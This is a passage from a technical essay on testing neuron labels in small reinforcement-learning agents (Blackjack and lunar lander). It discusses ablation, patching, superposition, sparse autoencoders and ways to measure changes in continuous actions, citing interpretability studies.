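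When a player holds 20 against a dealer's 9, the true gap in average value between sticking and hitting is 1.61 in favour of sticking. A dealer who starts from a 9 and draws until reaching 17 or more ends on 20 with probability 0.120, on 21 with probability 0.061, and otherwise finishes lower or goes over 21. Sticking therefore wins with probability 0.819 and loses with probability 0.061, which is worth 0.76 on average. Hitting loses at once unless the next card is an ace, which has probability 1/13 and makes a 21 worth 0.94 on average, so hitting is worth −12/13 + 0.94/13 = −0.85.

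Lower hands take more steps because the player may draw again, but the calculation works the same way, from high sums down to low ones. The results agree with *Expected Value Blackjack*, Michael Shackleford's table for an infinite deck. It is practical to compute such values for a whole game. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (Song, 2026) does so for a casino version with doubling and splitting, which has 4,600 decision situations.

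In the next table, positive numbers favour "stick" and negative numbers favour "hit". The last two columns show what should happen if an experimenter switches the neuron off without changing the cards, assuming that the network's gap equals the true gap.

| Neuron | Hand | True gap | Neuron's push | Gap without the neuron | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 against a 9 | +1.61 | +0.43 | +1.18 | stick, as before |
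| 13 | 6 against a 9 | −0.25 | −0.94 | +0.69 | stick instead of hit |
| 17 | 15 against a 9 | −0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | stick instead of hit |

By this calculation, turning off neuron 28 alone should leave the agent sticking on 20 by a wide margin. This contradicts the natural reading of the published test, that neuron 28 caused the agent to stop sticking when the hand fell from 20 to 14 and the neuron turned off. The true advantage of sticking differs by 1.72 between the two hands, and the neuron accounts for about a quarter of that. For the prediction to fail, the network would have to underestimate the advantage of sticking on 20 by almost 1.2, on a scale where a win is worth 1.

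Neuron 13 looks much more influential. Its push is almost four times the true gap, so the rest of the network must favour sticking on a 6, a mistake that neuron 13 corrects. The mediated effect is about two and a half times the total effect because other neurons offset part of the change.

The prediction for neuron 17 is too close to rely on. With a hand of 15 against a 9, hitting and sticking are almost equally good, and an error of 0.06 in the network's gap would reverse the result. Jiang and colleagues happened to pick a state in which even a weak neuron can change the action. With a hand of 20, the same neuron would have the same effect on the gap if its activation were the same, but the agent would stick regardless.

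Running the experiment in the other direction can give a different answer. Suppose the experimenter turns neuron 28 back on at 2.04 when the hand is 14 against a 9. The true gap favours hitting by 0.11, but it becomes 0.32 in favour of sticking, so the agent should stick. Neuron 28 would then be enough to change the action in this state without being needed for it in the other. Neuron 17 shows the opposite pattern, since restoring its activation with 15 against a 5 should leave the agent sticking, by 0.09. A report that a neuron "causes" an action therefore needs to specify the state and the direction of the change.

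### Setting a neuron by hand

Researchers have three common ways to change a neuron's activation directly while the state stays the same.

Ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero or to its average. Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is often off, but for one that is nearly always on, such as Blackjack neuron 6, it gives the rest of the network an unusual input. The average can be just as unusual, since a neuron that is at 0 in most states and near 2 in the rest may average 0.3, a value it hardly ever takes. Ablation also removes the neuron's typical contribution along with whatever it adds in a particular state, while a label concerns only the difference between the neuron's on and off states.

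Patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another real state. In the Blackjack example, the experimenter runs the network on a hand of 14, stores neuron 28's activation, runs the network again on a hand of 20, and inserts the stored value. This gives the mediated effect from the formula above. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on such methods, calls this an interchange intervention and shows that mediation analysis works with either patching or ablation. For the three Blackjack neurons, patching and ablation give the same result because the stored value is zero after the rectifier. The inserted value is realistic on its own, but its combination with the other 63 activations may never occur in play.

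Clamping holds the neuron at a chosen value while the agent runs for many steps. It can show whether a neuron affects a whole landing and not just one decision, but the results are harder to interpret. Once the first action changes, the craft follows a different path, which affects all later activations. A clamped agent may also drift into states it never encountered in training, where almost any interference would make it crash. It makes sense to measure the effect on single decisions in recorded states before running the agent with the neuron clamped.

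All three can miss an effect because of compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair in language models, in which other parts of the network change their output after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. The final output may then barely change even though the removed part normally mattered. Within a single decision, this can happen for neurons in the lander's earlier layers, but not for those in its last hidden layer, because no later layer can compensate. Over a whole landing, the agent can also make up for failing to fire an engine at one step by correcting at the next.

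A simpler form of the problem does affect the last layer. If several neurons favour the same action, removing one of them doesn't change the action, as the calculation predicts for neuron 28. Reporting the change in the score gap as well as any change in action is therefore better. If the gap shrinks from 1.61 to 1.18, the neuron has a measurable influence even though the agent still sticks.

### A test that separates two labels for neuron 5

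The published violation doesn't show which of neuron 5's two labels is better. For a level, slowly drifting craft, the first version's formula is true everywhere except in a strip from −0.25 to 0, while the revision's main term, X4, is true only to the right of 0.23. Both labels are therefore true at 0.27 and false at −0.24, although −0.24 is only 0.01 inside the strip where the first version's formula is false.

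The labels disagree at other positions. The last column below adds a third guess, a straight line through the two activations that Jiang and colleagues published. This guess represents the simple idea that the neuron responds to how far right of the pad the craft is, though the neuron need not follow a straight line, because two layers of rectifiers come before it.

| Horizontal position | First version's formula | Revision's X4 | Straight line through the two published values |
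|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (published) | on | on | on, 4.00 |
| 0.10 | on | off | on, about 1.2 |
| −0.24 (published) | off | off | off, −4.48 |
| −0.30 | on | off | off, about −5.5 |

Running the network at two more positions, 0.10 and −0.30, would test all three hypotheses. If the neuron is on at both, the result is consistent with the first version's formula. If it is off at both, the result is consistent with X4. If it is on at 0.10 and off at −0.30, that would count against both published labels and suggest that the boundary lies near the pad, at about 0.03 if the line is right. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone who has the trained agent or can reproduce it could run this test with little work.

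The outcome would settle which label fits better along this one line of states. To find out whether neuron 5 affects the choice of engine, the experimenter has to vary the position and the neuron separately. That takes four runs, with the neuron at 4.00 and then at zero for each of the two published positions. If the agent stops firing the left engine at position 0.27 when neuron 5 is set to zero, the neuron was needed for that decision. If the agent keeps firing that engine, the switch to the main engine in the published test came from other neurons, or at least didn't depend on this one alone.

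As with "stick" and "hit", neuron 5's effect on the choice of action depends on its weight towards the left engine minus its weight towards each other action. Jiang and colleagues found that neuron 5 was the main contributor to the left engine's score, but that isn't enough to establish its effect on the choice.

One advantage of the lander over Blackjack is that no chart gives the best engine to fire for a craft at 0.10 with a particular speed and tilt. If a label correctly predicted when the agent stops firing its left engine, we would learn something we didn't already know from the rules.

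### What similar tests have found

Researchers have rarely tested explanations of agents by experiment. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three of those claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a well-known story is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, but when they moved the pattern of bricks sideways or mirrored the scene, the bright area didn't follow the tunnel as it should have. In Amidar, where a character fills in a board while avoiding enemies, the map was bright around the displayed score. Tampering with that score made the agent earn less and often die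 early, so the agent did depend on it in some way. Yet the maps looked much the same whether the tampering did a lot of harm or a little.

Unlike the four violations, the Breakout test changes the state in a way that should leave the explanation true, and checks that nothing relevant changes. For neuron 28, the equivalent would be to change a hand of 20 to 18, which keeps the label true, and check that the neuron stays on and the agent still sticks. Without such controls, a neuron that responds to almost any change in the hand would pass the violation test as easily as one that fits its label.

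Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, used patching to test neuron labels in the language model GPT-2 XL. A larger model, GPT-4, had written the labels, which were short descriptions such as "days of the week". They first checked how well 300 descriptions matched their neurons' activity, all from the small group that GPT-4's own scoring method had rated highest. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the inputs that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the inputs that activated them fitted the descriptions.

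Huang and colleagues needed tasks whose answer depends on the concept in the description to test whether the neurons had a causal effect. They illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a capable model completes with 2024. An experimenter runs the model on that prompt but replaces the chosen neurons' activations with those from the same prompt with the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should now output 2001. The tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. They chose the neurons to patch in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's descriptions, and by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better, but a large effect required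 patching hundreds of them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

That result is discouraging for single-neuron labels, but it doesn't apply directly to a small agent. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, while the Blackjack and lander agents have about nine thousand, and their labelled neurons feed straight into the action scores. By the calculation above, neuron 13 alone can probably change a decision. Jiang and colleagues also choose labels by how well they match the recorded activations, which is closer to Huang and colleagues' successful method than to GPT-4's descriptions. But for small agents too, a plausible label, even one with a high score, can be no better than chance as a guide to which neurons to change.

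*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest positive result in a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent chooses discrete moves in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Each layer of its network holds 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these activations to predict whether and from which side the agent would later step onto the square, and whether and which way it would push a box off it. Each answer corresponds to a direction in the 32 activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

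The evidence so far showed only a match, so the researchers intervened. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal, where the agent takes the short one by default. During play, they left the puzzle unchanged but added the direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which tests a specific prediction about a whole sequence of moves. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

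| Layer | Agent takes the long path: learned direction | Random direction | Box takes the long path: learned direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and is an average over five sets of directions. Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each type and produced the rest by rotating and mirroring them, so the levels are less varied than 200 separate designs would be. Results for the random directions also varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Still, the learned directions worked better in every comparison, and by a wide margin in the third layer.

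In five of the six comparisons, the random directions produced the predicted detour in more than a quarter of cases, despite being unrelated to the agent's plan. A changed action in any of the four violations is therefore weak evidence for a label until we know how often an unrelated change would have produced it. An easy control for the labelled neurons of Jiang and colleagues is to apply the same patch to each of the other neurons in the layer, in the same states, and count how many also change the action.

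## Is a single neuron the right thing to label?

The Sokoban experiment changed an agent's route by adding weighted combinations of 32 activations, whereas Jiang and colleagues label neurons one at a time. Labelling single neurons works best if the network represents each concept in a single neuron. If a concept is spread over many neurons, an accurate label for one of them can describe only part of what drives an action.

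### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more quantities than it has neurons. Each quantity has a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several patterns. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes these directions as nearly at right angles, which limits how much the quantities interfere with each other. Superposition also depends on few quantities being present at once.

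An invented lander layer with two neurons and three conditions shows how this works:

| Condition present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both legs down | 1 | 0 |
| falling fast | 0 | 1 |
| tilted | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The next layer can distinguish the three conditions by comparing the two neurons' activations. This would fail if the craft had both legs down while falling fast, because activations of 1 and 1 look like a strong tilt, but that rarely happens.

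Neuron 1 is on when both legs are down or when the craft is tilted. If the two conditions are equally common and never coincide, the label "both legs down" has a Jaccard score of 0.50, while "both legs down OR tilted" scores 1. A formula with OR can therefore describe a mixed neuron perfectly if the vocabulary contains both conditions.

An incomplete label passes the violation test more easily. Lifting the legs of a level craft turns neuron 1 off, so "both legs down" passes, although it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. Only a tilted craft with its legs in the air would reveal the omission. Ablation is misleading here too. If an experimenter sets neuron 1 to zero while the craft is tilted, the layer holds 0 and 0.7, which the next layer processes as a mild case of falling fast. Any change of action would then come from this false signal, not from the absence of the tilt.

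A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, and the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives others. For example, a layer may have enough neurons for all its concepts but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, as in the rotated image network of Bau and colleagues. This seems the likelier cause in the lander agent, because each layer has 64 neurons and there are only 26 atomic concepts, although the agent may also compute quantities that the vocabulary lacks.

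### Sparse autoencoders

A well-known neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) cited it when they argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and many in the field turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the first step, the encoder:

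c = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the list of the layer's activations, W_enc is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, b_dec and b_enc are learned constants, and ReLU is the rectifier. Each number in c is the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training minimises the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the size of c. A heavier penalty leaves fewer features active, as *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains for robot policies.

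Three features can separate the concepts mixed in the two invented neurons. The feature "both legs down" has weights (1, −1), "falling fast" has weights (−1, 1), and "tilted" has weights (1, 1) with a constant of −1. A tilted craft activates both neurons at 0.7, which gives feature values of 0, 0 and 0.4, so only the third feature is on. A craft with both legs down gives 1, 0 and 0. Researchers can label these features, violate their labels and clamp them as they would neurons.

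Using a sparse autoencoder requires training a second model, and the features it finds depend on the number of features it can learn and the strength of its sparsity penalty. Sparse autoencoders can also find features that look interpretable in networks with random weights, so these features need to be compared with those from an untrained network, just as neuron labels do.

### Wider networks match their labels less well

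In the revision, Jiang and colleagues varied the width and depth of the network, and every size solved the task. The average Jaccard score for their labels fell steadily as the layers grew wider. If lack of room were the main cause of mixed neurons, wider layers should have had cleaner neurons. Three layers gave the best match, and given both results, they used three layers of 64 neurons. They attributed the fall to a wider network having its knowledge "distributed across more units".

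The published scores are therefore a favourable case. Anyone who applies the method to an existing agent cannot choose its width, and should expect lower scores if the agent is wider.

But a falling average doesn't prove that concepts have spread out. The neurons of a wider network might respond to narrower conditions than a vocabulary with four intervals per variable can express. Or the network might have as many well-labelled neurons as before, plus many poorly labelled ones that lower the average.

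Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found something like the second pattern in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion. They counted neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained network. The number of these shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A network with 100 times as many neurons would thus have 10 to 25 times as many shared neurons, but the fraction of its neurons that are shared would fall to between a tenth and a quarter of what it was. The shared neurons also became more selective as networks grew, while the rest still responded to a mix of things.

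For larger agents, the number of neurons above a given score, and how strongly those neurons influence the action, would therefore be more informative than the average score. Jiang and colleagues show that labelling every neuron becomes less useful as agents grow, but they don't establish whether the important neurons become harder to label.

### The dispute in late 2026

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that introduced superposition but now thinks it was misread. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.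 Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with newer architectural features, without changing its size or data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent. Across networks spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If a lander network behaved this way, its Jaccard scores would fall as it widened, even though its neurons were becoming more precise.

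*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, reports tests on another Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the expert layers raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish with 95 per cent accuracy between passages where the neuron fired and random text. The strong activations were easier to describe and more important to the model, which is another reason to doubt the Jaccard score's cut-off at zero. The paper also reports some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

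In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron adds the word "John" in response to unrelated prompts, some about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and others about who wrote the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

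Their distinction is helpful for agents. A neuron in the last hidden layer of a DQN has one fixed weight towards each action, so it changes the action scores in the same proportions whatever activates it. These weights can give the neuron a clear role even when its label looks arbitrary. For example, the long chain of ORs in the label of lander neuron 41 may list different situations that call for the same engine.

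Other evidence counts against labelling single neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need per word or word fragment to keep error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody could explain a prediction by listing that many neurons, even if each had a perfect label. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons called principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than single neurons did.

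Given these studies, labelling single neurons seems more reasonable than it did in 2023. But the studies concern language and image models, which learn from very large collections of text or pictures. A small agent trained on one game may organise its neurons differently.

### Features and neurons in agents

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent, a six-layer network of the type used in language models, sees a board of nine objects and has to put each one into the right one of four buckets. A hidden rule assigns every shape to a bucket, and the game only accepts or rejects each move. The study used two rules that never assign a shape to the same bucket. The agent isn't told which rule is in force, so it has to try a move and switch to the other rule if the game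 rejects it.

They trained the autoencoder on the activations from which the agent chooses its moves. For each concept, such as "the agent chose a circle", they collected every feature for which the concept was present in at least 80 per cent of the decisions where the feature was on. Recall is how often at least one of these features was on when the concept was present. Group precision is how often the concept was present when at least one of them was on.

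| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The features for a bucket have a recall of 1.000, but they are on in nearly as many decisions where the agent chose another bucket as in decisions where it chose that one. When recall is 1, the Jaccard score equals the precision, so these groups would score about 0.51. The shape groups would score about 0.60, the same as the weakest published Blackjack label. The games differ too much for a ranking, but the features are clearly not a cleaner match by this measure.

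Tan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores from its features, so it is not surprising that the features reveal the chosen bucket. The researchers didn't test single neurons for comparison or change any features to see whether the agent's moves changed. Some individual features are more interesting, such as one that is on when the agent's first move sends a circle to bucket 1. Those moves succeed about half the time, as expected if the agent is trying out one of the two rules.

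Researchers have compared neurons and features directly in Sokoban, and the neurons did better. The network has 96 "channels", each of which is one neuron copied across every square of the board. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled 75 of the channels by hand, many of them with a direction in which a box or the agent will later move. They then edited activations according to these labels in 10,000 recorded steps to try to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for features, which were directions taken from trained linear classifiers. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the classifier directions.

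Sparse autoencoders brought no improvement either. In the earlier *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), their features for the agent's actions scored on average 5.9 per cent lower on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, than channels did. Every interpretable feature was already present in some channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues, however, give the same label to more than one channel. Six channels represent the downward movement of boxes, and three represent the upward movement. Although the neurons in this agent are easy to interpret, the concepts still span several of them.

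### Are the neurons with clear labels the important ones?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave an early and influential reason for doubt. They measured how selectively each unit of an image classifier responded to one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then ablated the units one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

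Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, later confirmed that removing one unit barely affects overall accuracy, but found that it can badly damage accuracy on a few classes. A unit's selectivity predicted this damage reasonably well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablating a trained network can't show whether it needed selective units in the first place. They instead penalized selectivity during training, and concluded that networks do not need to learn it and that it sometimes hurts performance. More recently, Dravid and colleagues found that ablating the selective neurons shared between models does disproportionate harm.

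The results are compatible, because a network can do without selective neurons in principle and still rely on the ones it has. They also suggest that an ablation test on an agent should count changed decisions separately for states where the label is true and states where it is false. Ablating lander neuron 19, the detector for both legs, may hardly change the average reward, since the craft spends most of a landing in the air. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for classes, not for features of the input, so their correlations are weak evidence about what ablation would do to a neuron labelled with a formula such as "left leg AND right leg".

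### When several neurons carry one concept

Suppose ten neurons in a lander agent all respond when the lander is right of the pad, and together they make it fire the left engine. Each neuron could have an accurate label and pass the violation test without being needed for the action. A reader could still predict the action from one neuron's label, but the prediction would succeed because the ten neurons together cause the action.

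In the last hidden layer of a Blackjack agent, such a group is easy to find because the mediated effects add up. The experimenter ranks the neurons by how far each moves the gap towards the new action, then patches them in that order until the action changes. No smaller group in that layer can change the action in that state.

Even so, the smallest group that works may not be the only one. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group in three small language models, using questions that require two facts. Patching the whole group changed the preferred answer to the intermediate fact in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the group contained two subsets that shared no neurons and were each enough to cause this change, so it would be arbitrary to call either one "the" representation of the fact.

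Yavuz also shows that a group of neurons can affect a model's output without carrying the concept. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. Blackjack neuron 6 is on in most states, so ablating it instead of patching it could also wrongly suggest that it carries a concept.

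When several neurons share a concept, a label for one of them can still be true and help to predict actions, but it needs that neuron's measured contribution beside it. An accurate entry for Blackjack neuron 28 would be "on for sums of 17 to 21; supplies about a quarter of the estimated shift towards sticking when the hand goes from 14 to 20 against a 9".

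## What counts as a change in behaviour when actions are continuous?

Each violation test that Jiang and colleagues report has a yes-or-no outcome, because the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions and either switches to a different one or doesn't. An agent that controls throttles can vary its actions continuously, so the experimenter first has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

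### Gaps and nudges

When an agent chooses from a discrete set of actions, switching off a neuron changes its choice only if this shifts the actions' relative scores by more than the gap between the top two. This is why switching off Blackjack neuron 28 should leave the agent sticking on a hand of 20.

A throttle has no such gap. In a typical PPO agent, the mean setting is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last-layer activations. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.1, so switching it off might lower the throttle from 0.60 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.0005, switching it off would lower the throttle only to 0.599. Both interventions change the action, as would switching off almost any other active neuron. Moving the craft slightly in any direction also alters the throttle a little, so nearly every label would pass a test that only checks whether the action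 changed.

### Four yardsticks

The simplest measure is the distance between mean actions. Let μ(s, n) be the mean action in state s with the neuron held at n. Patching then changes it by Δμ = μ(s, N(s′)) − μ(s, N(s)), and the distance is

‖Δμ‖ = √(Δμ₁² + Δμ₂² + …),

with one term per throttle. If the main throttle goes from 0.6 to 0.5 and the side throttle from −0.2 to 0.1, the distance is √(0.01 + 0.09), or about 0.32.

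Distance doesn't capture the direction of a change, which is usually what a label predicts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* measures the share of time steps on which a robot arm moves in the direction predicted by a clamped feature's name. In π0.5, a robot policy that outputs real numbers, clamping a feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random features gave 0.48. The arm consistently moved the wrong way, but by distance alone this would have counted as a large effect and therefore a success.

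A second measure takes account of how random the agent's actions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give its form for both kinds of action. For bell curves whose spread σ stays the same, it is

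D = Σ Δμⱼ² / (2σⱼ²),

summed over the throttles. A shift of 0.1 with a spread of 0.2 gives 0.01 / 0.08 = 0.125. The same shift with a spread of 0.05 gives 2, since the agent would rarely have strayed that far by chance. For a menu, with p(a) and q(a) the probabilities of action a before and after the change,

D = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)).

If the probability of "stick" falls from 80 to 56 per cent, the divergence is 0.128, about the same as in the first throttle example. This makes the divergence attractive for comparing PPO agents with different action formats. It doesn't work for an agent that never acts at random, such as a trained DQN.

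The third measure is the change in the next state. The experimenter runs a simulator from the same state once with each action and compares the resulting states. For example, *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) uses a frictionless cart. At each step of 0.05 seconds, an action *a* between −1 and 1 adds 0.05*a* to the cart's velocity, and the cart then moves by 0.05 times its new velocity. Raising the action from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the next velocity by 0.01 and the next position by only 0.0005. This measure captures the action's physical effect, but one step is often too short for that effect to be noticeable.

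The fourth is the change in return, the total reward over an episode. It shows whether the neuron matters for the task, but very different changes in behaviour can produce the same change in return. In the lander, the final reward for a crash is 200 points lower than for a landing, so a clamp that turns one landing in twenty into a crash lowers the return by 10 points on average. Gymnasium also deducts 0.3 points for each frame in which the main engine fires, so a clamp that makes it fire for an extra 33 frames in every landing lowers the return by about the same amount.

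Divergence can also rise while return stays the same. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues took a PPO agent that controls the eight leg joints of a simulated four-legged robot. They altered its weights step by step, in directions chosen to preserve its reward, until the divergence from the original actions reached 1.0. The return stayed at its original level over 30 starting positions, even though the altered agent had moved one of the extra leg beats in its gait from the front left leg to the back right. Random changes to the network that produced the same divergence reduced the return by more than half. The experiment altered weights rather than a neuron, but in both cases divergence and return cannot substitute for each other.

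### One decision or a whole landing

Over many steps, the agent can correct for an experimenter's interference. Suppose a clamped neuron always adds 0.1 to the thrust of Shamass's cart. If nothing corrects for this, a cart that starts at rest moves 1.26 units in 100 steps and is still accelerating. If the agent's rule is to set the thrust to −2 times the position minus 2 times the velocity, the cart with the same clamp settles 0.05 units from its target. The clamp adds the same amount to each action in both cases, but it moves the cart 25 times as far when nothing corrects for it.

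Success rates can also miss a change in behaviour, because feedback can let a robot correct its movements and still complete the task. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switched off features in a robot policy and measured how far the arm strayed from its usual path. Among runs where the robot succeeded both with and without the edit, the mean deviation was 4.47 cm for features tied to events in the task and 1.84 cm for random ones.

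A small error can change the outcome of a landing when the agent has no time to recover, for example if an intervention delays the lander's engine just above the ground. Because the effect on one decision can differ from the effect on the whole landing, a result should specify how many steps passed between the intervention and the measurement.

### The lander's dead zones

Deciding what counts as a change is harder still in the continuous lander because its engines stay off over part of the throttle range. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the main engine is off below 0, and its power rises from 50 to 100 per cent as the setting goes from 0 to 1. The side boosters are off between −0.5 and 0.5. Beyond those limits, the left or right booster fires at 50 to 100 per cent power.

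The table applies the first two yardsticks to five changes of setting, with a spread of 0.2 for the divergence.

| Change of setting | Distance | Divergence | Effect on the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | none |
| Side, 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.125 | right booster goes from off to 55% |
| Main, −0.9 to −0.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | none |
| Main, −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.125 | goes from off to 52.5% |
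| Main, 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.125 | goes from 75% to 80% |

The two largest changes by either measure have no effect. Three changes that look identical have effects ranging from a small increase in power to switching on an engine.

This assumes that the agent uses its mean setting. If it samples from its bell curve instead, as PPO agents do in training, the dead zone no longer has a sharp edge. With a spread of 0.2, moving the mean side setting from 0 to 0.4 raises the chance that the right booster fires from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent. Moving it from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the chance from 40 to 60 per cent. The first change, which has no effect when the agent uses its mean setting, now has the larger effect, so a report on this environment has to specify whether the agent was sampling.

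The "continuous" lander is thus partly discrete. Its main engine is off or on, and its side boosters are off, firing left or firing right. That makes six combinations, with variable power whenever an engine fires. The default version has only four actions because it never fires the main engine and a side booster together. For a label such as "right of the pad", whether the left booster fires is probably the most useful measure, since it means the same thing in both versions. But this measure ignores how strongly the booster fires, so a label that passes the test in both versions may still not predict finely graded actions.

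### Agents that use only the extremes

Even without dead zones, many agents with continuous actions rarely use the middle of the range. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why with optimal control theory. If an action a between −1 and 1 pushes on the system in proportion to its size, its value at any moment is b · a minus whatever the action costs. Here b is the future reward gained per unit of push, and depends on the state. The best action then depends on the form of the cost:

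| Cost of the action | Best action if b = 0.6 | Best action if b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| the absolute value of a | 0 | 1 |
| a² | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With no penalty for pushing, the best plan switches between full power in one direction and full power in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. A penalty proportional to the push, such as one for fuel use, adds "off" as a third setting. Of the three options, only a penalty on the square of the push favours intermediate values. The lander's penalty for each frame of firing resembles the fuel penalty, which fits Gymnasium's reason for making on/off engines the default.

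Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues then tested how far this holds for trained agents. They took four learning methods, including PPO, and replaced the usual bell curve over actions with an output that can only choose the minimum or maximum for each action dimension. On most of the simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, the restricted agents did about as well as the originals. In several tasks, the original agents also mostly acted near their limits, although they could choose values in between. Restricted agents trained to copy unrestricted ones performed well on every task except making a humanoid walk.

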